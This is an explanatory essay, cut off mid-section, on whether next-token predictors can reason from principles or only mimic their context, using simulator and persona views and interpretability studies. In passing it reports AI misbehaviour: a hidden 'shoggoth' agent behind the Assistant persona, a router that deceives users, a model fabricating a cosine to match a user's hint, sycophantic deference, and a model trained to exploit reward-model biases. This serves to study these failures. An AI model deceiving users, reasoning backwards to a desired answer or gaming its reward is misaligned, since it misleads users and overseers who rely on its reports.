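# Whether context-mimicking and principled reasoning can be told apart in next-token predictors

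## How a text predictor becomes an assistant, and the view that it only simulates

A large language model is a neural network that outputs a probability for each possible next piece of a text, given the text so far. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such networks. When asked for advice on a moral question, these assistants often take a side and offer a general principle to support it. People disagree about what it means for a system that works by prediction to offer such a principle. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes a similar but wider dispute, in which some researchers credit the models with human-like linguistic and cognitive capacities and others attribute the same performance to shallow pattern matching.

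The dispute about principles concerns two ways an answer can come about. In context-mimicking, the answer matches the tone, opinions or examples in the text before it, whether or not those are reasons for it. In what people roughly mean by principled reasoning, a general consideration supports the answer in the case at hand, and the model gives the answer for that reason. If a user writes three angry paragraphs against a tax and then asks whether the tax is fair, either process could produce a "no", and the two replies could be identical word for word. Whether the difference corresponds to anything in a next-token predictor depends partly on what its training aims at, and a modern assistant is trained in several stages with different aims.

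### Tokens, contexts and the probability of a text

Models read and write tokens, which are words, parts of words, punctuation marks or emojis. The context is all the text available to the model at a given moment, including what it has already written. For every context, the model outputs a next-token distribution, which gives each token in its vocabulary a probability, with the probabilities summing to one. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) writes this distribution as $P(w_{n+1}\mid w_1 \dots w_n)$, where $w_1 \dots w_n$ is the context and $w_{n+1}$ is the next token.

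The network outputs only this list of numbers. To generate text, a small program draws one token from the distribution, appends it to the context, runs the network again, and repeats. Because the draw is random, the same question can get different answers.

Next-token probabilities also fix the probability of a whole text. The rule, which readers will find in textbooks such as Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, is to multiply them:

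$$P(w_1,\dots,w_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(w_i\mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})$$

The sentence "Lying is wrong." can be split into four tokens, the last being the full stop. With invented numbers, a model might give "Lying" a probability of 0.001 as the first token of a text, "is" 0.3 after "Lying", "wrong" 0.1 after "Lying is", and the full stop 0.5 after "Lying is wrong". The probability of the whole sentence is then 0.001 × 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.000015. If the sentence followed other text, such as the opening of a con man's memoir, all four probabilities would change.

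The formula is an identity of probability theory, so it holds for any distribution over texts, including the texts a scrupulous judge would write. It does not specify what kind of process computes the factors, so it does not by itself show that every output is only a continuation.

### Base models

In the first and longest phase of training, developers show the network an enormous corpus of text and adjust its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) so that it gives more probability to the tokens that came next. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the goal as maximising the likelihood of the training data. In practice, this means minimising the sum of the negative logarithms of the probabilities the network gave each token. For the sentence above, the sum is $-\ln 0.000015$, or about 11.1, and no term in it depends on whether lying is wrong.

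A network with only this training is a base model. It needs more than memory to predict a varied corpus well. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a page that begins "What is 347 × 28?" and goes on to a worked solution. To continue it correctly, the model needs the algorithm for multiplying large numbers. The paper also describes a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David for a job reference without knowing that he wants the same job. A plausible continuation requires some representation of what each of them wants and what Linda doesn't know.

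A base model will continue any text, so it is a poor assistant until someone arranges the context. The simplest way is for the developer to write a dialogue between a human and a helpful "Assistant", put the user's question in the human's part, and let the model continue the Assistant's. Marks and colleagues mention an early version, from 2021, that placed fourteen sample conversations before the user's question. The network's weights stay the same, but the most probable continuation is now a helpful reply.

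### Training by examples and training by reward

Developers want an assistant more dependable than a good script can produce, so they train the base model further. This stage is called post-training. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), a study of the energy that language models consume, describes the sequence for Olmo 3, a family of openly documented models. A shared base model first trains on examples of worked-out thinking, then branches into variants. The "Instruct" variant trains on further examples of instructions and replies, then on preferences and by reward. The "Think" variant goes straight to training on preferences and by reward.

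In supervised fine-tuning (training by examples), the model still learns to predict a corpus, but a small, hand-picked one in which the assistant always behaves as the developer would like. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) defines this stage as training on pairs of prompts and responses with the same next-token-prediction loss as before.

Preference training differs from predicting a fixed collection of text. Its data are pairs of responses to the same prompt, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected, and training makes the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one. The collection is still fixed, but half of the responses in it are examples of what to avoid.

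Training by reward uses no fixed collection of responses. The model writes its own, a scorer rates them, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. The scorer may be a second network trained on human judgments, as in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early experiment of this sort. It may also be a fixed program, such as one that checks whether the final answer to a mathematics problem is right.

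Reward training often includes a brake, and the brake matters for the question of what the result still predicts. Let $p_0$ be the model before this stage, $p_\theta$ the model in training, and $R(x)$ the reward for a text $x$. *SuperHF* (2023) gives the quantity to minimise as

$$-\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_\theta}[R(x)]+\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\theta\,\|\,p_0)$$

The left-hand term falls as the average reward rises. The right-hand term is a penalty for moving away from the starting model: $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average of $\log(p_\theta/p_0)$ over the new model's own texts, and it is zero only when the two distributions agree. The constant $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. Now define a target distribution

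$$p^*(x)=\frac{1}{Z}\,p_0(x)\,e^{R(x)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Writing out $\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\theta\,\|\,p^*)$ gives the quantity to minimise plus a constant, $\beta\log Z$. The best possible $p_\theta$ is therefore $p^*$ itself, which is the old model with each text reweighted by its reward.

Suppose, for example, that a user asks for an opinion on a weak poem, and the starting model gives a flattering reply 80% of the time and a candid one 20%. The reward is 2 for candour and 0 for flattery, and $\beta$ is 1. The candid reply's weight becomes $0.2\times e^2$, about 1.48, against 0.8 for flattery, so candour rises to 65%. Halving $\beta$ raises it to 93%. A reply that started out a million times rarer than the candid one would stay a million times rarer at the same reward, and only a large reward could make it common.

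The resulting model no longer predicts any collected body of text. At the optimum, the original predictor's probabilities are still a factor in the new model's probabilities. Real training runs stop short of that optimum, and with no penalty for departing from the original predictor, the best strategy would be to put all the probability on a single highest-scoring text. One can therefore describe the same system by saying that reward has directed a predictor towards an aim, or that it has narrowed down which texts the predictor continues.

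In practice the stages also feed one another. *OdysSim* (2026) describes models that simulate human behaviour, and their reward training optimises for success at the simulation tasks "rather than corpus likelihood alone". The researchers trained one expert model per task by reward, let the experts write 58,702 examples, and then trained a single model on those examples in the ordinary supervised way. On paper that last step is prediction of a corpus. But reward shaped the corpus, and so a model can take in the products of reward training while its own loss function never mentions reward. (The project also shows that reward and simulation are compatible: here the reward was for simulating people well.)

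### The simulator view

A language model can continue a sermon in one window and a swindler's letter in the next. In a 2022 essay, the pseudonymous writer Janus proposed calling such a system a simulator. The term distinguishes a rule from the things that develop according to it. The model is the rule, which determines how any given text is likely to continue. The speakers who appear in the text are "simulacra", the characters that the rule produces. Janus compared the model to the laws of physics. When a student fails an exam, nobody concludes that the laws of physics don't know the material, even though they govern how the student's pen moves. Similarly, if a character in a model's output believes that the earth is flat, it doesn't follow that the model does.

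Janus also argued that we need not suppose there is an agent behind the roles that wants only to predict well. Such an agent should try to make its texts easier to predict, or to avoid being switched off. But in pre-training the network receives only text that others have written, and the loss compares its probabilities with the token that actually followed. Its own predictions never enter the context, so training puts no pressure on it to favour text whose consequences would make prediction easier.

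That seems right for base models, but it doesn't apply to reward training, which scores text the model itself has sampled. There, an early word becomes more likely because it leads to a better-scoring ending. Janus's reason for ruling out an agent behind the characters therefore no longer holds at that stage, though this doesn't prove that reward training creates one.

Shanahan and colleagues proposed a more cautious version of this view. To use words like "believes" and "wants" about chat systems without taking them literally, they described the systems as role-playing. The hidden script at the start of a conversation describes a character, and the system then plays whatever character the conversation has established so far, including one that the user has gradually coaxed it into playing. They admitted that "role play" suggests an actor who has studied a part in advance, which a language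 model hasn't done. At each point, the model maintains a range of characters consistent with the text, and each further token narrows that range.

Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with a guessing game. A user asks the system to think of an object and then tries to identify it with yes-or-no questions. A human player would pick an object and stick to it, but the model only makes each answer fit the earlier ones, without having picked anything. When the user gives up, the model names an object. If the user regenerates that reply, the model will sometimes name a different object that is just as consistent with every earlier answer. Shanahan and colleagues noted that the system could avoid this by writing the object down in a hidden monologue. Models that write out their reasoning before they reply can do this, so the example is less persuasive for them. Still, the game raises the question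 of whether a principle that an assistant offers on request, after giving a verdict, helped produce the verdict or was generated afterwards to fit it.

They argued that there is no hidden speaker with beliefs or goals behind the characters, and that it is "role-play all the way down". But they limited this account to base models, and assistants since then have had a great deal of training that base models lack.

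### The persona selection model

Marks, Lindsey and Olah, writing for Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, extended the account to trained assistants in February 2026. They claim that a model learns in pre-training to simulate many different personas, or characters it can produce in text, drawn from the real people, fictional characters and AI systems in its corpus. They also claim that post-training refines one of these personas, the Assistant, and that users of an AI assistant are mainly talking to that persona.

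The formal statement of *the persona selection model* puts this in terms of probability. The base model contains, implicitly, a distribution over what the Assistant might be like: helpful, rude, manipulative. Each training episode, a prompt $x$ with a response $y$, counts as evidence. Personas that would have given that response gain weight and the others lose it:

$$P(\text{persona}\mid x,y)\;\propto\;P(\text{persona})\times P(y\mid x,\text{persona})$$

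The result is again a distribution, which the conversation narrows further. To predict what the assistant will do, we ask what the Assistant, as the model represents it, would do. Marks and colleagues use the same reasoning to explain why training a model on one narrow habit can change its behavior in unrelated areas.

Like the reward-weighted distribution above, the formula multiplies an old probability by a factor that favours some outcomes. The similarity is suggestive, but I wouldn't rely on it.

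A reward favours any text that scores well, whether or not a recognisable character would have written it, but the persona formula favours a text only by favouring characters who would write it.

Two measurements fit the claim that post-training installs a default character. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) compared the task preferences of Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, with no persona prompt and with the prompt "You are a helpful assistant." The two sets of preferences correlated at 0.975 over 200 tasks, so the prompt changed them very little. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) took text that a model had written in another role and measured how improbable each token was for the same model in its Assistant role. The tokens were much more improbable than usual at first, but became less so as the text made the role evident. A strong starting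 assumption should weaken in this way as the context supplies evidence against it.

In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) see this as a real revision of the simulator view. In the older view, characters were too fleeting and too numerous for any one of them to matter much. But researchers can re-identify and study an assistant that recurs across millions of conversations with much the same values.

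The claims are also weaker than they may sound. Marks and colleagues allow that post-training teaches new abilities, that the Assistant varies with context, and that a language model can drop out of character or play the part badly. They also leave open whether knowing all of the Assistant's traits, beliefs and goals would be enough to predict everything the system does. They call this the question of how exhaustive their model is, and they sketch a range of answers.

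At one end of the range of views, the network is a "shoggoth", an alien creature wearing a friendly mask. It has its own aims, plays the Assistant only as long as that serves them, and could use the role to advance them. Knowing the Assistant's character would then be a poor guide to unusual situations, where the network might stop playing the role. At the other end, the network is like an operating system or a neutral simulation engine, and the Assistant is a person inside the simulation. Any goals are the Assistant's, and the engine does not pursue them.

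They also describe an intermediate possibility, a router, which is a simple learned mechanism that chooses which persona to produce. In their example, a base model has two personas, Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Developers train the model to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model might learn a version of Alice who lies, or it might generally produce Alice and switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, the system reliably deceives its users by following a rule that neither persona holds, since Bob is sincere and Alice never discusses the Olympics.

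One reason to expect the persona to explain most of the behaviour is that a base model can already simulate people with goals, and adapting that ability is presumably easier for the training process than building a second source of goal-directed behaviour from scratch. However, networks that start from random weights have learned superhuman chess and Go by reward alone, with no human characters to draw on, so reward can produce goal-directed behaviour without a persona. Marks and colleagues expect longer reward training to give more opportunity for this, but they didn't find their model a worse predictor during 2025, when post-training grew substantially.

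In their most telling experiment, they wrote a user's message offering two tasks, a harmless probability puzzle if a coin came up heads and a script for poisoning a city's water supply if it came up tails. The message broke off just before the result, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue it, so the model was writing the user's words, not the Assistant's. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across 50 variants, with the tasks and the sides of the coin swapped, the trained model leaned towards the outcome with the task it preferred, while its base model typically stayed near 50%.

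A strictly neutral engine should not do this, because the outcome of a coin flip doesn't depend on which task a chatbot prefers. The result counts against the purest form of the operating-system picture, but it doesn't establish that there is a shoggoth. The Assistant's traits may affect everything the model writes, or the model may have learned to predict stories in which events go the Assistant's way. Outside the chat format, the trained models also mostly still behave like base models. Given only the words "Please write me a poem about cats", Claude Opus 4.6 treated them as part of a programming notebook and continued with the file's metadata.

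### Whose principle would it be?

Suppose a novelist writes a clerk who finds a wallet and returns it. She returns it because she thinks it isn't hers to keep, and also because the novelist made her honest forty pages earlier and the scene had to fit. Both explanations can be true, since the first is about the character and the second is about the writing. If an assistant is a character that a model continues, then "it refused because deception is wrong" may be an explanation of the first kind, and "it refused because refusal was the probable continuation" one of the second. The open question is whether the first explanation also describes the system or only the character.

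Philosophers have proposed several owners for whatever beliefs and values there are. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that users talk to "quasi-agents" tied to the memory of a particular conversation, not to the model in the abstract. Beckmann and Butlin add two candidates. One is the stretch of a conversation during which a single persona is active. The other is the mechanisms in the model that produce that persona wherever it appears. Keeling and Street (2026), in *What's it like to be a chat?*, locate the character outside the model. They argue that the user and the model sustain it together, as players do in a role-playing game. They consider it real because nobody could predict the conversation efficiently without attributing a mind to the character. They are responding to Jonathan Birch, who considers the persisting character an illusion.

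Whether a principle is attributed to the character or to mechanisms in the model affects what would count as context-mimicking. Keeling and Street hold that the user's words help to constitute the character. If so, an answer that draws on those words may be both in character and principled, and it is no longer an obvious objection that the model only took the answer from the context. If the principle belongs to mechanisms in the model, that objection still applies.

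When the character changes, a principle could change with it or continue to shape whatever the model writes. Beckmann and Butlin report a study that found an internal signal for how much a model favours a task. In the default assistant, the signal was strong for creative writing and weak for writing a phishing email, but it became strong for phishing in an "evil" persona, so those preferences changed with the character. In the coin experiment, by contrast, the Assistant's preferences showed up in lines that were not the Assistant's.

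## Three things "principled reasoning" could mean

Suppose the owner of an online shop is talking to an assistant about marketing. At turn 2 she asks for ten fake customer reviews of a new face cream. The assistant declines, explaining that fake reviews mislead buyers. The conversation moves on to slogans, newsletters and packaging, and stays friendly. At turn 12 she asks for "sample testimonials" for the product page, and the assistant writes six, with first names and star ratings.

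The transcript fits three explanations. The assistant may never have had the principle it gave at turn 2. Perhaps the word "fake" resembled requests that post-training had taught the model to refuse, and ten turns of cheerful marketing talk then made more marketing copy the likely continuation. Or the assistant may have had the principle but failed to recognize that testimonials are a kind of review. Or it may have applied the principle correctly, if "sample" meant filler text that the owner would replace with real customers' words before the page went live. Choosing between these explanations requires some idea of what it means to have a principle, and people who argue about this often mean different things.

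### Where an answer comes from and how the model reaches it

People who complain that an assistant "just copied its context" are making two claims. One is about source, that the answer's content came from the context and not from what training had stored in the weights. The other is about process, that the model copied or recalled the answer instead of working it out.

The two can vary independently. *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (2024) defines source by comparing answers to one question. A model asked for the capital of France with nothing else in the context answers "Paris", the context-independent answer. If the context contains "The capital of France is London" and the model follows it, it answers "London", the context-dependent answer. The model doesn't have to work out either answer, because it recalls "Paris" from its weights and copies "London" from the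 context.

A model can also work out an answer from facts stored in its weights. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completed with "Austin". They traced how internal features (patterns of activity that often correspond to a recognisable concept) influenced one another, and found that "Dallas" led to "Austin" partly through features for Texas. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". So it had combined two stored facts, although a direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin was also active. The tracing method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so the example shows that such steps occur, but not how often.

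The remaining combination is working something out from the context. Suppose the shop owner pastes in her returns policy, which covers unopened goods for thirty days, and asks whether a customer who opened the jar on day ten can have a refund. The context contains the rule and the facts but not the answer, which is no.

"Fake reviews mislead buyers" could be a memorised slogan. If post-training included thousands of refusals containing that sentence, the model might produce it whatever else the conversation contained. The sentence would then be as context-independent as "Paris", and the model would have produced it without reasoning. Independence from context is therefore poor evidence that a model is reasoning from a principle.

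Some critics of machine reasoning conflate the source of reasoning with its process. *CoT is Not True Reasoning* (2025) defines imitation by its source, as reproducing patterns, styles and structures from the training data. It defines true reasoning by its process, as combining known rules in new ways, manipulating abstract variables, and grasping cause and effect. The same reasoning can fit both definitions. A pupil who learned long division from a textbook reproduces a structure she has observed and also manipulates abstract quantities.

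Working something out is also not enough for principled reasoning. Lindsey and colleagues asked the same model to find the cosine of 23423 and multiply it by 5. The model couldn't compute the cosine directly, and the user claimed to have got 4 as the final result. The model worked backwards, dividing 4 by 5, and presented 0.8 as though it were the cosine. When the researchers changed the user's figure, the model's working changed to match. On an easier problem, which needed the square root of 0.64, the model reached the right answer whatever figure the user suggested. The backward calculation was real arithmetic, but it didn't support the answer. In the same way, if the conversation was already heading towards writing testimonials, an assistant at turn 12 could work backwards to an argument that they are harmless.

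### Why sensitivity to context is not mimicry

Applying a principle requires facts about the case. "Don't mislead buyers" rules out the testimonials only if certain facts hold, such as that the page will go live with them and that visitors will think real customers wrote them. The assistant can get these facts only from its context, so it could not apply the principle if it ignored that context.

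*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) defines moral competence as the ability to act in accordance with moral principles. Most of the skills it lists under that definition concern the case at hand, including identifying the morally relevant features, weighing them, and recognising when information is missing. The missing information at turn 12 is what the owner means to do with the text, so the most competent reply may be to ask her.

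The same issue arises with facts, where researchers have measured it. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) studied how models defer to users' false beliefs. They took multiple-choice questions that four frontier models answered correctly, added a claim in favour of a wrong answer, and varied who made the claim. The models followed the claim more often when the prompt gave its source a better record of accuracy. When the user and an apparently reliable source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer sided with the source more often than with the user. Telling the models that only a private grader, and not the user, would see the answer made little difference. These results suggest that models defer to users partly because they revise their answers in light of new information, which is useful, but give too much weight to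 bare assertions.

Making a model more stubborn would not be an improvement. In the same experiments, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's position 21% of the time, against 78% for Claude Sonnet 5, but it also revised its answer for a credible source much less often, even when it should have (27% against 98%).

These were questions of fact, but the same distinction applies to turn 12. The owner's plans for the page, unlike her friendliness, are evidence about whether anyone will be misled. Shapira and colleagues also judge a revision by the support available at the time, whether or not the new answer is right. By that standard, if the owner had credibly but falsely said the testimonials were filler, an assistant that wrote them would still have applied its principle properly to the information it had.

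### The three readings

People explain in three ways what would make it true that the consideration about misleading buyers, and not the tone of the conversation, produced the answer.

On the mechanism reading, principled reasoning is a distinct internal process that researchers can find and alter separately from copying. The same process must contribute to the model's verdicts in different cases that fall under the principle, so that disabling it changes the answers about reviews, testimonials and invented endorsements together. Disabling it should also leave the model's ability to copy from its context largely intact, and vice versa. *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models* (2025) proposes a similar two-way test for factual recall and multi-step reasoning, in which disrupting the circuits for either should leave the other intact.

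On the robustness reading, a model reasons in a principled way if its answers change with relevant features and stay the same when only irrelevant ones change. Let $V(x)$ be the model's probabilities for the possible verdicts in situation $x$. If $x$ and $x'$ agree on every feature the principle makes relevant, then $V(x)$ should equal $V(x')$. If they differ on such a feature, $V$ should change in whatever way the principle requires. This definition depends on someone specifying which features are relevant, but it doesn't refer to the model's internals.

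*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) turns a similar idea into measurements. Verdict stability requires that rewording a situation not change the verdict. Monotonicity requires that, as a single factor such as the amount of harm rises, the verdict may switch at some threshold but may not swing back and forth. An assistant that refused every request would pass both tests, so the paper adds cases in which everyone affected prefers one option and the relevant authority permits it, and counts choosing the other option as a failure. In one scenario, an agent monitoring a chemical leak may not intervene without a manager's approval. In some versions the manager has approved, and an agent that still holds back has failed to respond to a relevant change.

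On the pattern reading, principled reasoning is behaviour that a stated principle describes and predicts well, whatever produces it. *Intentional Systems* (1971), an early philosophical source for this approach, is about systems whose behaviour people can at least sometimes explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to them. In *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, Kempt and Lavie (2026) apply a similar standard to language models. They hold that reasoning "can, in fact, be purely behavioral", so imitating the steps of human reasoning can be reasoning if it solves problems or produces new information. They also think such reasoning is brittle.

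The pattern reading has to compare the principle with other descriptions, because a bad description can fit a small sample perfectly. Both "it declines to write text that would mislead buyers" and "it declines when the request contains the word *fake*" predict the refusal at turn 2. The two rules give different predictions at turn 12, where the word is missing, and if the testimonials were meant for publication, the keyword rule predicts the response better. The principle describes the assistant's conduct only if it predicts better than such alternatives over a stated range of cases.

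### How the readings come apart

A model could have the right process and still give the wrong answer. *Reason to Rote* (2025) reports on small models trained from scratch on tasks such as four-digit addition, with some wrong answers in the training data. The models memorised the errors, but their general mechanism for addition was still present when they produced a memorised wrong sum. Similarly, an assistant might have a process that detects the harm to buyers, while a stronger tendency to continue the marketing copy determines what it writes. It would then have the principle under the mechanism reading but not under the robustness reading.

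It is hard to tell from the outside whether a process ran and was overridden by another, or never ran. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) describes an internal conflict when a user offers a wrong opinion, in which the model's preference shifts towards the user's answer in the middle-to-late layers. This looks like knowledge being overruled, but the paper also notes that, with the opinion present, the model never established a strong preference for the correct answer.

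Robust answers can also come from many separate heuristics. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, examined how several models complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They found individual neurons that respond to simple patterns, rather than a single procedure like the column subtraction that children learn. One neuron is active for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and slightly raises the scores of numbers in that range. Many such small contributions together make 158 the most likely answer. About 200 neurons in each of the middle and late layers, roughly 1.5% of the total, were enough to get the sums right. The models had not memorised the sums either, since the heuristics cover whole ranges of them.

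An assistant could avoid misleading buyers in much the same way, with one habit for the word "fake", another for invented names, and another for star ratings. With enough habits, its answers might track deception closely across many requests. Nikankin and colleagues call their bag of heuristics a mechanism, and it may well be separable from copying. But such a collection doesn't meet the mechanism reading as defined here, because the verdicts don't depend on a shared process. Removing the habit about star ratings would leave the habit about invented names in place. Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, thinks this is how language models work in general. In his view, outputs that look like reasoning reflect approximate statistical regularities in how a model maps contexts to next tokens, without any explicit logical mechanism.

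An assistant's conduct can also fit a principle only in ordinary conversations. If nearly everyone who wants fake reviews asks for them plainly and early, a principle against misleading buyers will predict almost all of the assistant's answers. The assistant might still write the reviews if the request came after twelve turns of small talk and used different vocabulary. Libert and colleagues found that a model's success in one of their scenarios did not predict its competence in another, which is a reason to state the range of any such pattern carefully.

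Although the readings are distinct, evidence for one often depends on evidence for another. Friedman and Duede (2026) point out in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that an internal state which looks like a belief might be what philosophers call an acceptance, something the system treats as good enough to act on without believing it. They distinguish the two by varying the context and the stakes, since beliefs should respond to evidence and acceptances also vary with practical stakes. Likewise, a component that is active whenever the assistant declines might represent harm to buyers, or only resemblance to the refusals the assistant was trained on. Researchers would need to test varied cases to find out which.

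Behaviour is ambiguous too. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) summarises what Haas and colleagues call the facsimile problem, the difficulty of assessing whether a model is reasoning about a moral problem or reproducing patterns from its training data. This difficulty matters a great deal on the mechanism reading, but it matters little on the pattern reading, which counts a good enough facsimile of principled reasoning as principled reasoning.

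### What it takes for the distinction to be coherent

A phrase can have three meanings without being meaningless. *In Defense of a Dogma* (Grice and Strawson, 1956) makes a similar point in response to W. V. Quine, who had dismissed the distinction between analytic statements (roughly, those true by meaning alone) and synthetic ones as illusory. The paper argues that blurred edges or ambiguous terms are reasons to clarify a distinction, not to reject it. It also argues that two contrasting terms mark some difference if people generally agree on which term applies to which cases, and the cases don't form a closed list.

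In *Two Dogmatists*, Pigden objects that agreement is too easy to reach. People can learn to group unrelated kinds of statement, such as definitions and the truths of arithmetic, and sort new examples the same way, even though only a discredited theory connects them. Grice and Strawson had partly anticipated this, allowing that people who hold a mistaken theory might sort cases consistently even though the property they believed they were tracking did not exist.

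This worry applies to language models. Readers might agree about which of an assistant's answers are principled, and keep agreeing about new ones, only because they all respond to a measured tone and the word "because". They would be agreeing about style, so shared usage is not enough. On a given reading of "principled reasoning", the distinction between it and context-mimicking is coherent if some possible observation would differ between the two cases, and if that observation is more than another impression of how principled the answer sounds.

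The observation may sort cases by degree. Fluency in a language has no exact threshold, but a conversation in Portuguese will soon separate a native speaker from a beginner. Similarly, an assistant that keeps its verdict under 95% of irrelevant changes is more robust than one that keeps it under 60%, even if nobody can name the percentage at which principled reasoning begins. But someone who holds that no answer from a next-token predictor could be principled, whatever the model does and whatever happens inside it, is not describing a difference between its answers.

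### What each reading predicts

For each of the three senses, the table lists what to expect from an assistant that has the principle against misleading buyers, assuming the owner intends to publish the testimonials as real.

| What changes | Mechanism reading | Robustness reading | Pattern reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant context, such as friendly talk before the request | The process still favours declining, though another process may outweigh it | The assistant declines just as often | The principle still predicts the answers in ordinary conversations, perhaps not in unusual ones |
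| Contrary examples accumulate, such as earlier replies with invented testimonials | The process still favours declining; if copying has outweighed it, weakening copying restores the refusals | The assistant declines just as often, unless the examples carry information about the case | The principle keeps predicting the answers if its stated range includes such conversations |
| A new kind of case arises, such as software that poses as happy customers in a forum | The same process contributes to the verdict | The verdict depends on whether people would be misled | The principle predicts the verdict better than a rule fitted to earlier cases |
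| Researchers alter an internal component | Disabling the right component changes all the verdicts under the principle and largely spares copying | No prediction about any particular component | No prediction about any particular component |
| Developers change the taught principle, for instance to permit invented reviews that carry a clear label | The new verdicts depend on a shared process, as the old ones did | Labels become relevant, and verdicts follow them even in cases absent from training | The new principle predicts the verdicts better than the old one |

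Contrary examples in an experiment can be evidence as well as pressure. If the earlier replies were all filler that the owner later replaced, they give the assistant some reason to think the next batch is filler too. A fair test would use examples that don't change what the assistant has reason to believe about the new request.

One model that Lindsey and colleagues examined is relevant to several rows of the table, although it had hardly learned a moral principle. Other researchers had trained it on text describing supposed biases in the scoring models used for reward training, and had then trained it to act on some of those biases. It began to act on others it had never practised, such as a supposed preference for poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the internal features that represented the biases, the probability of such a verse fell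 from about 48% to about 12%. The model had applied a general lesson to a new kind of case, through components that researchers could alter.

The same model had also been trained directly to put chocolate in recipes. When asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, it answered "Chocolate", mainly through pathways that responded specifically to recipes and bypassed the general features. Yet suppressing the general features still changed the answer to "vegetables", so the general lesson and the rote habit had both contributed to the original answer.

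## The argument that every output is only a continuation

Comparing an assistant's verdicts on fake reviews, testimonials and forum software makes sense only if a next-token predictor could give an answer for a reason. Some people think it could not, and their argument needs no experiments:

1. A language model draws every output from a probability distribution that depends on the context.
2. Anything a system draws from such a distribution is a continuation of the context.
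3. A continuation does not come from a principle.
4. So no output of a language model comes from a principle.

If this argument is right, everything a model writes is context-mimicking, and there is no principled reasoning to distinguish it from. The assistant that declined to write fake reviews would have had no principle against misleading buyers, and no amount of good conduct could show that it did.

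The first premise is true of these systems. The second is also true if "continuation" means only text that comes next with some probability. The third sounds plausible because the word usually suggests more than that. Someone who merely continues a speech keeps its tone and general direction without asking whether any of it is right. The argument works only if the second and third premises are both true under the same meaning of "continuation".

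### Two defences

Højer states the argument formally. Let $V$ be the model's vocabulary and $L$ the longest context it accepts. A trained model is then a Markov kernel $\kappa_\theta$, a fixed function that takes any context of up to $L$ tokens and gives a probability for each token in $V$. Its output depends only on the current context. On this account, saying that a model "reasons" can only describe regularities in this function.

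Højer defines two such regularities. Let $t$ be a change to the context $x$ that preserves its logic, such as a rewording. The function is approximately invariant if

$$d\big(\kappa_\theta(\cdot\mid x),\,\kappa_\theta(\cdot\mid t(x))\big)\le\epsilon$$

where $d$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of tokens. The other regularity concerns a rule of logic that leads from $x$ to a conclusion $y$. The function respects the rule if $\kappa_\theta(y\mid x)\ge 1-\delta$, with $\delta$ small. (This measure needs one designated conclusion per context. Premises usually imply many things, and two different continuations can't both have a probability above one half.)

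Training pushes the function towards the frequencies in a corpus, and the loss doesn't require either regularity. Where a model has them, Højer regards them as artefacts of the data, and he prefers the term "inference", in the statistician's sense, to "reasoning". But training may still produce a regularity that the loss doesn't require, just as some pupils come to understand a subject because that is the easiest way to pass an exam, even though they could pass without understanding it.

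Kambhampati (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, describes what the function does more concretely, as approximate retrieval. A database returns a stored record exactly, whereas a language model rebuilds a likely completion word by word by combining patterns from its training text. He thinks these models lack "principled reasoning", by which he means something stricter than answering because a general consideration supports the answer. It often involves computationally hard search, and it requires being able to establish from first principles that a hunch is correct.

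Kambhampati compares the models to n-gram models, which predict a word from counts of how often it followed the preceding $n-1$ words. He reckons that the model behind the original ChatGPT was roughly a 3,001-gram model. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{14{,}097}$ possible contexts of 3,000 tokens, so almost every long conversation is missing from any corpus and has no count. An n-gram model would have to fall back on the last few words and would lose track of the conversation. A language model usually keeps track of it, so it must compute its probabilities in some other way, which the word "retrieval" doesn't specify.

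His evidence comes from his group's tests of GPT-4 on Blocks World, a classic set of planning puzzles about stacking blocks. GPT-4 produced correct plans about 30% of the time. When the researchers disguised the names of the objects and actions without changing the structure of the problems, its performance collapsed. Ordinary planning programs had no trouble with the disguised problems. The new names may also have made the problems harder to read, but the result suggests that GPT-4 relied heavily on familiar wording.

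The collapse argument is supposed to hold without this kind of evidence. If GPT-4 had solved every disguised puzzle, it would still have been drawing tokens from a distribution, so by that argument its plans would still have been continuations. Kambhampati had a testable hypothesis about particular models, and the way they generate text doesn't determine whether it is true.

### A multiplication program that predicts tokens

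The rule that multiplies next-token probabilities into the probability of a whole text also works in reverse. If $P(w_1,\dots,w_n)$ is the probability that some process begins a text with those tokens, then

$$P(w_{n+1}\mid w_1,\dots,w_n)=\frac{P(w_1,\dots,w_{n+1})}{P(w_1,\dots,w_n)}$$

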